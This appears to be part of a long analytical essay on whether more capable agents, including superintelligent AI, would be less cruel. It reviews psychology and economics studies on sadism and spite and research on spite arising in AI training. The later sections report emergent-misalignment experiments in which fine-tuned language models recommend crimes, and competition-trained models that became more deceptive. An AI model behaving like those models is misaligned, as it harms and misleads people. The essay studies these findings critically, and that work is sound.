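Simulations may be harder to make harmless. Sotala and Gloor discuss Bostrom's idea that a superintelligence might study human psychology by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals, to estimate whether it will meet other civilisations. Removing the suffering could make the results less accurate, since a simulation of how people behave in a famine, for example, could hardly leave out hunger.

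Even a superintelligence that cared about suffering might accept a great deal of it. Sotala and Gloor consider one that tries to maximize happiness minus suffering. By one of Bostrom's estimates, each second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives, so a year spent designing painless robots would lose about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The superintelligence might instead send out robots that suffer, because the delay would lose more happiness than their suffering would subtract.

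### Whether more capable agents would need victims

Sotala and Gloor also report a more hopeful argument by Ben West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". On his view, people keep animals in factory farms because that is the most efficient way to produce meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became more efficient. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour in this way.

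*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, extends this reasoning to artificial superintelligences (ASIs) whose aims conflict with ours. People farm animals because they can't yet make the same products from scratch as cheaply. They breed dogs into shapes that cause chronic pain because they have no other way to get what they want from a dog. An ASI that was barely strong enough to defeat humanity might fight a long war and then use the survivors as workers. A much stronger one might win within days and build everything it needed. By this argument, the stronger system would cause less suffering, although people would be no better off otherwise, since it would probably kill them all.

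On this account, suffering rises as agents become capable enough to use other beings, and falls when they become capable enough to do without them. The suffering people cause working horses may have passed its peak, but the suffering they cause chickens doesn't seem to have reached it. A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that wants its victims to suffer. Another objection, discussed in the post itself, is that a weak ASI might fail and so alert people to the danger, but the post's claim is only about systems that succeed.

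A footnote to the post concedes that the substitutes an ASI builds might themselves suffer. This is a serious difficulty, because the examples don't show that suffering is inefficient. A tractor outperforms an ox because it is stronger and doesn't tire, and it would even if oxen felt nothing. Artificial workers wouldn't have an ox's physical limits, so their capacity to suffer might not make them worse at their jobs. It might even make them better. Sotala and Gloor mention Bostrom's suggestion that anxious or unhappy minds could be the most productive, though the economist Robin Hanson expects digital workers to be generally happy.

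More capable agents would therefore probably stop using animals, but they might replace them with something else that suffers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's forecast that unintended aims would usually be neutral towards what we value is not very reassuring here, because a neutral agent would choose whichever worker needed the fewest resources, whether or not it suffered.

### Concern, price or law

Indifference itself would end only if people came to care about the suffering. Suppose the egg producer switches from cages to growing egg protein in tanks because tanks cost 98 and cages cost 100. The hens are safe for now, but if higher electricity prices raise the cost of using tanks to 103, she will go back to cages.

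A law can protect the hens even when cages are cheaper. By Becker's reasoning, if the harmless method costs 5 more and inspectors catch one offender in ten, a fine above 50 will make an indifferent, risk-neutral producer switch to it. A more capable producer might be better at hiding from inspectors, which would require a higher fine.

The law also has to cover her competitors. When four cafeterias in the Swiss experiment raised the price of meat, sales at the other eight on campus rose by about 15%, and Salvi and colleagues found that the added emissions there cancelled out the benefit. A surcharge at all 12 would have left customers with fewer alternatives. But somebody has to care enough to pass such a law and be strong enough to enforce it, and a superintelligence with no rivals could ignore it.

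Even weak concern for suffering is enough to make an agent choose the harmless method if it costs only slightly more than the harmful one. If the difference is $1, an agent who would pay $2 to prevent the suffering makes the same choice as one who would pay $200. Cheap substitutes might therefore end most factory farming without anyone becoming more compassionate.

It also matters whose suffering a system cares about. Sotala and Gloor warn that a superintelligence programmed to care only about humans could be indifferent to all other minds, including those it created. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning AI systems with society's present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent. For example, a system that learned its values from an ordinary shopper might pay a little more to spare a hen from suffering, but nothing to spare a computer program that could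 suffer.

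## Whether cleverer or more reflective people are less cruel

Researchers need a measure of cruelty to check whether cleverer or more thoughtful people hurt others less. Most harm has some possible motive besides wanting the victim to suffer, so experimenters have set up situations in which hurting someone brought no money, safety or revenge, and recorded who still did it.

### Bugs and noise blasts

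Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, asked 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. The bugs had names (Muffin, Ike and Tootsie), and the machine for killing them was a coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so none died.

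Nineteen students chose to kill the bugs and another 19 chose to help. Buckels and colleagues deliberately left out any pleasant or neutral job, which they expected most people to choose, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of students are sadists. The bug killers had the highest average score on a sadism questionnaire, with items such as "Hurting people is exciting". A score one standard deviation higher went with roughly double the odds of choosing to kill, after adjusting for sex, fear of bugs and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). Without the adjustments for sex and fear of bugs, the result could have been chance.

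Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who took another job, but nobody had asked them how they felt beforehand. In *Those who (enjoy to) hurt*, Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues (2024) asked 120 students, most of them women, how they felt before and after a similar task. Students who scored higher on coldheartedness, one component of psychopathy, tended to report a larger rise in pleasure after grinding bugs. How people see the victim matters too. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes an experiment in which people who thought of themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them.

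The second experiment by Buckels and colleagues is the source of the claim that only sadists will work for a chance to hurt an innocent person. Another 71 students played a reaction game against an opponent who didn't exist. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise, but the opponent always set the noise to zero. In one condition, 39 of the students had to count letters in paragraphs of nonsense before they could deliver each blast.

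Students with higher sadism scores did this boring task more often (a correlation of 0.40). The correlation for psychopathy was 0.22, but with so few people the difference between the two could easily be chance. When Buckels and colleagues adjusted for the other dark traits, the result for sadism was not significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.08), and judging by their reported statistics, this analysis used only about 27 people. The experiment suggests that some people will go to some trouble to hurt a stranger, but it is weak evidence that they are all sadists.

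The sadism questionnaires may not measure a trait distinct from psychopathy. *A systematic review and meta-analysis examining the relationship between everyday sadism and aggression* (Thomas and Egan, 2022) describes sadism as different in theory from the other dark traits because it involves an appetite for cruelty. But *The next distinction without a difference* (Blötner and Mokros, 2023) found that short questionnaires on sadism and psychopathy gave almost perfectly correlated results, and *Measures of Subclinical Psychopathy and Everyday Sadism are Still Redundant* (Blötner, Spormann and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this.

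*Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* measured people's reactions to descriptions of someone causing emotional harm. Everyday sadism scores correlated at 0.37 with willingness to cause similar harm, but at only 0.13 with feeling good about it. High scorers may therefore include many people who don't mind hurting others and fewer who want to. This matters for predicting what reason would change, because a callous person, unlike a sadist, will accept a painless substitute.

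How common sadism seems also depends on how broadly it is defined. *Cruelty in the Everyday* (Ward, 2025) counts online trolling, workplace bullying and pleasure at other people's misfortunes as sadism. Buhler thinks almost everyone has weak forms of it. But someone who laughs when a rival trips may never think of tripping him.

### Burning other people's money

Economists have studied cruelty using lost money instead of pain, because money is easier to count. Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The pleasure of being nasty*, introduced the joy-of-destruction game. Two players each receive some money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy, which earns them nothing. When some money also disappeared at random, so that players could hide what they had done, they destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. They rarely destroyed any when each player could see what the other had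 done.

Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the hidden destruction to pleasure in being nasty, and the restraint in the open game to fear of retaliation. But the players met repeatedly, so someone who lost money at random might have blamed the other player and retaliated. The players also had nothing to do except destroy money or leave it alone, and some may have destroyed it out of boredom.

In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2011), Abbink and Herrmann had people play a similar game only once, so nobody could retaliate. Players still destroyed money more than twice as often when they could hide that they had done it. Many people seem to want to avoid looking nasty, even to a stranger who can't retaliate.

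In Zizzo and Oswald's (2001) *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, most participants paid to destroy other players' money. However, the experimenters had given some players extra money that they hadn't earned, so the others may have been trying to even things up. The results of these games are hard to combine into one estimate. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, which presents two meta-analyses of them, describes research on antisocial behaviour as smaller and more varied than research on helping.

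How often people punish those who cooperate depends a great deal on where they live. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter let students in 16 cities contribute to a common fund and then pay to punish one another. Students in Muscat and Athens often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, while students in Boston and Melbourne seldom did. Because all the participants were students, differences in intelligence probably explain little of this variation.

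### Malice, rivalry or noise

*Inferring Hidden Motives*, by Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, gives an unusually high estimate of ill will towards strangers. Their Utility Bayesian Model describes how people infer what someone else values by revising their guesses after each choice they see that person make. In a task measuring what people actually value, 73 undergraduates repeatedly chose between two ways of giving points to themselves and another student, such as 3 points each or 3 for themselves and only 1 for the other.

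Stanley and colleagues then fitted a formula to each student's choices. They report that 33.33% of the students gave negative weight to the other person's points, although no whole number of students out of 73 gives that percentage. They conclude that malice, at least towards anonymous strangers, is not rare.

Some of this could be noise, because the students had eight seconds for each choice and received course credit instead of money. Eight of them (10.96%) had a negative weight on their own points. Stanley and colleagues suggest that these students were masochistic or self-sacrificing, since nobody gains strategically by losing points, but carelessness would explain it equally well. The average weight was 0.68 on students' own points and only 0.05 on the other's. If careless choices can push the first estimate below zero, they can push the second below zero much more easily.

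The fitting method was also slightly biased towards finding malice. When Stanley and colleagues tested it on simulated players, it underestimated the weight they gave the other player's points by about 0.05 on average. A student who gave those points a small positive weight of 0.03 would therefore tend to score −0.02 and count as antisocial.

Rivalry is harder to rule out. The formula gives a weight to each person's points, then subtracts something for each point by which the chooser is ahead or behind. In the simplest, proportional version of such a formula, the following two people would make the same choices.

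| | Kind, but hates being behind | Malicious, but dislikes being ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own points | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Weight on the other's points | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Loss per point ahead | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loss per point behind | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value of 5 for self, 3 for the other | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Value of 2 for self, 4 for the other | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both people also put the same value on every other allocation, so no set of choices could show which of them was malicious. Stanley and colleagues' full formula can separate them only because it lets people react more or less than proportionally to larger amounts. In tests on simulated players, two of the three settings that control this were estimated poorly, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.39 between the true and estimated values. Stanley and colleagues were also surprised to find that students minded being ahead more than being behind, the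 pattern in the table's right-hand column. Both findings may come partly from how the formula divides up the same choices.

The students also knew that they might meet the same person again. Stanley and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the spite, because punishing a stranger can benefit the punisher later. A different formula fitted 37 of the 73 students better than the one used to calculate the headline figure. The experiment shows that some students will lower a stranger's score, but it does not show that a third of people want strangers to suffer.

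The same caution applies to the finding that the other students were kind but self-centred. Stanley and colleagues report that these students weighted their own points, on average, about nine times as heavily as the other person's. But there were only 30 of them, and a few who cared almost nothing for the other person could have raised that average considerably. The average share of weight they gave their own points was about 75%, which is closer to three to one.

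### Violence that fails

Outside the laboratory, much violence seems to gain the attacker very little. Baumeister, Smart and Boden took as a premise that only a minority of violence is rational and instrumental. In support, they cited other writers' claims that most crimes bring in little money, torture rarely produces accurate information, and most murderers soon regret what they did. They did not count cases themselves.

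This list shows that violence often fails to get people what they want, not that they want violence for its own sake. A robber who gets $20 and a prison sentence still committed the robbery for the money. Baumeister, Smart and Boden also counted only material rewards, so the minority of cases they classed as instrumental excludes a man who beats up a rival to win respect, even though he too used violence to get something.

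If a lot of violence is a mistake, cleverer people should commit less of it, and they do. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, studied about 700,000 Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test at around 18. Men with lower scores were more likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. Between full brothers, who share parents and usually a home, the association was only about half as strong, so family background seems to explain much of it.

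Clever criminals may also be better at avoiding conviction. *Association between intelligence quotient and violence perpetration in the English general population* (Jacob, Haro and Koyanagi, 2019) used people's own reports instead of convictions. Of people with an IQ in the 70s, 16.3% said they had been violent in the past five years, compared with 2.9% of those with an IQ in the 120s. Respondents may have lied, and cleverer ones may have been more careful about what they admitted.

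Even if the whole difference is real, cleverer people may not have less desire to hurt. They tend to have better jobs, which they would lose by going to prison, and can more often get their way by arguing or hiring a lawyer. A sadist who has a good job and thinks ahead therefore has a strong reason to stay out of fights.

### Intelligence and dark traits

Some psychologists have suggested that clever people might become more manipulative because they are good at it, which they call the evil genius hypothesis. Another suggestion is that less clever people might exploit others to make up for having fewer honest ways to succeed. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relationship between intelligence and the Dark Triad in either direction.

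*Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019), a meta-analysis by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, found a very weak negative correlation between intelligence and psychopathy, estimated at −0.07. If both traits follow a normal distribution, about 52 of every 100 people with below-average intelligence would be above average in psychopathy, compared with about 48 of every 100 people with above-average intelligence. Cleverer people tended to score slightly lower on the emotional side of psychopathy, which includes callousness, but slightly higher on the interpersonal side, which includes charm and manipulation.

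Neither meta-analysis was designed to measure sadism. If Blötner and Mokros are right that questionnaires on sadism and psychopathy measure much the same thing, the result for psychopathy should roughly apply to sadism too. But it would then be more informative about callousness than about a desire for others to suffer.

These correlations could be weak partly because of who takes part in the studies. Suppose intelligence correlated at −0.20 with cruelty in the whole population. Among students at a selective university whose intelligence varied only half as much, the correlation would be about −0.10, and a study of 70 students would usually fail to detect it. If callousness fell or rose only among people far cleverer than almost anyone alive, these samples would not show it.

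### Stopping to think

A person can be clever without reflecting much, so psychologists also measure need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. In *Less Thought, More Punishment* (2004), Sargent found that Americans who scored higher on it were less supportive of harsh punishments for crime, and confirmed this in a nationally representative sample of about 1,800 people. A further study suggested that this is because people who enjoy thinking look for more complicated causes of behaviour, and so find it harder to attribute a crime to simple wickedness.

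This fits the idea that reflection weakens the desire for retribution by changing beliefs about responsibility. But Sargent measured opinions about policy, and someone can oppose long sentences because he doubts they work. People who enjoy thinking may also differ from others in ways the survey did not cover.

An experiment can avoid that problem by making some people wait before they decide. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to make the other player lose 8.

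Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, found that people who had to answer straight away accepted fewer than 20% of low offers, while those who waited about ten minutes accepted between 60% and 80%. Most of those who would have rejected the offer in anger seem to have decided they would rather have the money.

Other delays have worked less well. Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg (2001), in *Emotions, Rejections, and Cooling Off in the Ultimatum Game*, made people wait an hour and found no effect. In *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015), Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz made people wait 24 hours. The wait reduced rejections when players were dividing tickets for a lottery with large prizes, but not when they were dividing ordinary amounts of cash. Perhaps people who wait think more about what they would lose by rejecting an offer, which matters most when the stakes seem high.

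None of these waits resembles the exercise Brandt had in mind, in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the relevant facts. A man who spends ten minutes on an unrelated task may calm down without learning anything about his desire for revenge.

Brain research suggests that rejecting a bad offer can take self-control. In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, Knoch and colleagues (2006) had 52 men respond to offers in an ultimatum game over 20 Swiss francs. They first used magnetic pulses to disrupt a frontal part of the brain involved in self-control, on either the right or the left side, and gave a third group fake stimulation. Men who received the pulses on the right accepted about 45% of the lowest offers, which were 4 francs, compared with about 15% of those offers in the left-side group and about 9% in the fake-stimulation group.

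The men with disrupted right sides still called the low offers very unfair. Knoch and colleagues concluded that these men had trouble resisting the money. On this account, giving up 4 francs to punish someone takes self-control, just as staying calm when insulted does. The groups had only about 17 men each, and the affected part of the brain does other things too, so self-control may not be the whole explanation.

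The delay and the magnetic pulses both made people accept more bad offers, although the delay gave them time to think and the pulses presumably made thinking harder. Both results make sense if people want both money and revenge, and act on whichever desire is stronger at the time. Self-control would then help someone set on revenge as much as someone who wants to forgive.

### Cleverer players cooperate more

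Intelligence has a clearer effect in games that people play repeatedly with the same partner. Jones (2008), in *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?*, compared prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. In this game, each player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. For each additional 100 points in a university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test, its students cooperated 5% to 8% more often. Universities with higher scores also differ in other ways, such as how wealthy their students are.

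In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested people's intelligence and used the results to sort them into groups that were otherwise very similar. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but the more intelligent ones came to cooperate much more. The effect was strong when players had to weigh a gain now against larger losses later.

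Suppose two players get 48 points each per round if both cooperate and 25 each if both cheat, while someone who cheats a cooperative partner gets 50. They expect to play four rounds, and a player who has been cheated will cheat from then on. If both always cooperate, each gets 4 × 48 = 192. If one cheats from the start, he gets 50 once and 25 three times, which is 125. A player who looks beyond the 2 extra points he could gain in the first round therefore ends up 67 points better off.

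A player who knows that a round is the last can gain 2 more points by cheating, with no later consequences. If he cares only about his own points, he will cooperate for as long as that earns him more and then stop. The experiment therefore shows that cleverer people are better at seeing when cooperation benefits them, but not whether they care more about their partners.

Some evidence suggests that thinking makes people less generous when they have nothing to gain from it. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies that pushed people to decide either intuitively or deliberately. Those pushed towards intuition cooperated 17.3% more when they had nothing to gain by cooperating, but there was no significant difference when cooperating could benefit them. This result is doubtful, because when 21 laboratories repeated one of the best-known experiments in 2017, making people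 decide quickly had almost no effect overall. Still, neither result suggests that thinking briefly makes people kinder to those who can't return the favour.

Victims who can't return a favour or retaliate are the safest for a cruel person to hurt. In the joy-of-destruction game, people were far nastier when they could hide what they did. Even the cleverest participants in all these studies depend on people who could punish or avoid them, so we can't tell from the studies how much of their good behaviour would continue if they became too powerful to punish.

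## Whether competition selects for cruel aims

Cruel aims could spread even if no agent ever adopted one through reasoning. Suppose 1% of agents are cruel, and in each generation cruel agents leave 10% more copies of themselves than the others do. After 49 generations most agents are cruel, although none has changed its aims. If rational agents protect their final aims, cruel aims spread more easily, because each copy keeps the aims it started with.

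Selection can make an aim more or less common even when reasoning changes no individual agent's aims. Whether cruel aims become common depends partly on whether cruel agents do better than others, which depends on what the competition rewards.

### Winning by making others lose

Suppose Alice can do something that takes 1 point from her and 3 from Bob, her only rival. If both start with 10, she ends with 9 and he ends with 7, which puts her 2 points ahead. This is a mistake if each player is rewarded for their own points, but it helps her if only the higher scorer gets a prize, or if only the higher scorer's strategy survives to the next round.

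The advantage shrinks when she has more rivals, because hurting one of them barely changes how she compares with the rest.

| Rivals | Fall in the average rival's score | Alice's gain on the average rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Alice's own score falls by 1 in every row, so the act never helps her if selection depends on absolute results. But having many rivals doesn't always remove the advantage of spite. If she could hurt all her rivals at once, for instance by fouling a well they share, she would gain 2 points on each of them however many there were.

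Caspar Oesterheld discusses this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Researchers often look for good strategies by holding a tournament in which every entrant plays every other, and honouring the top few. Oesterheld imagines that players occasionally get the chance to lower an opponent's score by 100 points without changing their own and without the opponent finding out. A player who wants to climb the ranking always has a reason to do this, even though it would be pointless if players were rewarded for their points. He also points out that, even in a large tournament, if only two entrants have a realistic chance of coming first and they can recognise each other, each is in effect the other's only rival.

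His solution is to split the entrants into two groups. Entrants play only against the other group but compete for rank only within their own, so nobody gains by hurting an opponent. But each entrant then faces about half as many opponents, which makes the results less reliable. Outsiders could also bring the problem back by publishing a combined ranking that people cared about.

Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in existing prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which give players few ways to hurt others without giving up much themselves, and expects complicated games to offer more such ways.

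Selection by rank favours spite more than sadism. Alice gains from Bob's lower score whether or not he suffers, and she gains nothing by tormenting a creature that isn't competing with her. She doesn't have to be spiteful either, since someone who wants only to win would also lower Bob's score. The two motives lead to different behaviour once the tournament ends, because a player who wanted only to win then has no reason to keep harming Bob.

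### Four routes to spite in AI systems

Training an AI system is a kind of selection, since it strengthens whatever produces high scores. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this selection could produce a spiteful aim.

One is spite as a commitment device. People known to be vengeful can deter thieves, and spite can similarly help in the game of Chicken described earlier. If both players dare, they crash and each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Suppose a spiteful player values each outcome at his own points minus the other player's. He values a crash at 0 and being the only one to swerve at −4, so he always dares. An opponent who knows this will swerve, and the spiteful player gets 5.

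Two spiteful players crash whenever they meet, which limits how far the trait can spread. If players meet at random and can see each other's preferences, ordinary players get an average payoff of about 2.7 against one another by randomising as well as they can. Spiteful players then do better than ordinary ones only while they make up less than about 19% of the population.

Spite can also be a proxy for reward. If training keeps whichever system beats the others, a system that wants the others to do badly will behave much like one that wants a high rank. Competition between groups may have had a similar effect on people. Macé and colleagues mention the hypothesis that hostility to outsiders evolved because groups competed for things that only one group could have.

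A system that learns by copying people may also learn to retaliate even when it gains nothing. Human negotiators tend to overestimate how much their interests conflict, so a system that copies them could learn to treat a negotiation as a contest even when a deal could benefit both sides.

The last route is faulty generalisation, in which a system learns something acceptable or narrow in training and extends it in a way nobody intended. It might learn to punish cheats and then come to want punishment for its own sake.

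Developers could take a precaution against each route. They could select systems on absolute results, replace games that only one side can win, or filter vindictive examples out of the training data. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that these precautions would work on a system whose developers had already lost control of its aims. Its final aims might not resemble the tendencies it showed early in training.

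### What spite does to a bargain

A spiteful agent minds a conflict less, because its opponent's losses partly make up for its own, and it enjoys winning more. Fearon's two states, for example, contest 100 units and each expect 30 from a war. Without spite, the range of splits that both prefer to war is 40 units wide.

Suppose each state now also loses half a unit of satisfaction for every unit the other gets. War is then worth 30 − 0.5 × 30 = 15 to each. A state that gets *x* units in a deal values the deal at *x* − 0.5(100 − *x*), which is more than 15 only if *x* is above 43.3. The range of splits that both prefer to war shrinks to about 13 units, so a small misjudgement about the other side is more likely to cause a war. If each state minds the other's units as much as it values its own, no split is better than war for both.

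In the same example, if only the first state is spiteful and its opponent knows it, the opponent has to offer more than 43.3 units. Without the spite, an offer just above 30 would be enough. Making an AI system that shares human values less spiteful might therefore get it worse deals from systems that don't share them.

Macé and colleagues still think that reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. Other agents may not know how spiteful a system is, or may have committed to a strategy before they could find out. The precautions also matter most for systems that have escaped human control, and people have less reason to want those systems to bargain well. Testing for spite is a harder practical problem, because developers want AI systems to punish cheating sometimes. A test has to distinguish a system that retaliates to prevent cheating from one that wants the cheater to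 be worse off.

### Emergent misalignment

Most experimental evidence about faulty generalisation comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a language model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning models (training already-trained models further) on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw.

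According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions, and the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for programming. Training on secure code had no such effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational. So the flaws in the code can't fully explain the change, and the purpose that the examples implied for the assistant seems to have mattered too.

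In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with other kinds of bad answers. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, without showing it any examples, could also cause the effect.

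The effect is common in some models, but most of their answers do not show it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned respectively on medical, financial and sports data, by sampling eight answers to each of 168 questions outside those subjects. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

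An answer can be misaligned without being cruel. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts. Someone who recommends robbing a bank may not want the cashier to suffer. Grading a model's answers also doesn't show whether it would give up anything to hurt someone, or whether it would accept a painless substitute.

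Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that a model learns many characters from human writing, and that training on bad answers strengthens the ones who would give them. If so, imitation and faulty generalisation both contribute to the misalignment, because the model learns villainous characters from human writing and narrow training then makes it act more like them.

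Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close 822 questions were to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to questions that were closer to the examples. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing the format of the examples while keeping their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They argue that a model that had simply become evil should be evil about everything. In models they had instructed to be evil, they found no consistent relationship between distance and evilness.

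That comparison is weaker than it sounds. It covered only four models, and their correlations under the evil instruction ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In one of the four, the instructed version depended on distance about as strongly as the fine-tuned version did. A character could also appear more readily on some subjects than on others. The finding about distance still matters because it suggests that developers could partly predict, before training a model, where bad behaviour will appear.

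It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful and safe financial advice. At first they found that about 40 safe examples restored the model's good behaviour and that further harmful advice no longer affected it. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and harmful advice could misalign the model again.

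Rao and colleagues conclude that the effect is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. Even the slower method that Wang and colleagues found for removing the tendency took only about 120 examples. The tendency is therefore not much like the aim of the ideally coherent Caligula, who would work to protect it. But these models had little opportunity to preserve the tendency, since the experimenters chose all their training data.

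El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition more directly by having models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and letting a simulated audience choose between two versions. They trained the models on the winning versions. Harmful content became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, though another's fell.

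The experiment gave spite almost no way to help a model win, even though spite should be most useful in a contest like this one, where two versions compete for each choice. A model could lower its rival's score only by writing something the audience preferred. The models became more likely to mislead their audience, as one would expect from an agent that wants to win and is indifferent to the harm.

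### Malevolent people and power

People also compete for power, and the winners may not be typical. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of the Dark Triad traits or sadism. They suggest such people might be over-represented among business, military and political leaders, because they often crave power and may be better at getting it. If 1% of people were malevolent, and each was ten times as likely as anyone else to reach high office, about 9% of office-holders would be malevolent.

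Althaus and Baumann's main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler reportedly had a film of his enemies' executions shown repeatedly. These cases show that sadistic people can gain enormous power, but showing that sadists are over-represented among leaders would require comparing their share of leaders with their share of the population. Althaus and Baumann also name rulers who rose in fairly autocratic systems and seem to have been more benevolent, such as Marcus Aurelius and Mikhail Gorbachev.

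They acknowledge that historians may notice malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm. Power may also make people crueler, in which case a survey of leaders would find many cruel ones even if selection had played no part. Better data would be hard to collect because researchers mostly study psychopaths in prison, and malevolent people with good self-control have strong reasons to avoid both diagnosis and conviction. Since dark traits have little or no consistent relationship with intelligence, choosing clever leaders would not reliably keep malevolent people out of power.

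Even if the suggestion is right, sadism may not be the trait that helps them gain power. Althaus and Baumann put most weight on Machiavellianism and narcissism, which involve manipulating people and wanting status. Dark traits tend to occur together, so a contest that rewards manipulation could bring some sadists to power by accident. People who are callous but not sadistic would probably outnumber them.

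### Selecting the other way

The rules of the contest matter as much for politicians as for tournament players. In a violent revolution, anyone reluctant to betray or murder his friends is at a disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann think that democracies probably select more trustworthy leaders, and that less combative politics would make it harder for malevolent people to rise. But they worry that some voters want an at least moderately malevolent leader, perhaps because they expect him to be ruthless on their behalf.

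If a country chose its leaders by lottery, malevolent people would have no advantage, and 1% of leaders in the example above would be malevolent instead of 9%. Althaus and Baumann say hereditary monarchy also removes the advantage, but this seems doubtful if the founder of the dynasty seized power by ruthlessness. They also say that genes explain a substantial part of the differences in people's personalities, so his heirs would be more likely than average to share his traits.

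Screening could do as well as a lottery and still let voters choose. Suppose 90 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly excludes 5% of everyone else. It would remove 81 malevolent candidates and about 46 others, and about 1% of those left would be malevolent. No such test exists, and current measures rely mostly on questionnaires and interviews, in which a clever candidate can lie. If the test caught only 20% of malevolent candidates, they would still make up nearly 8% of those left.

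Althaus and Baumann hope that brain scans might eventually be harder to fool. They also warn that a government could misuse a trusted test by declaring its opponents psychopaths. A malevolent ruler already in power would have the strongest motive to do so.
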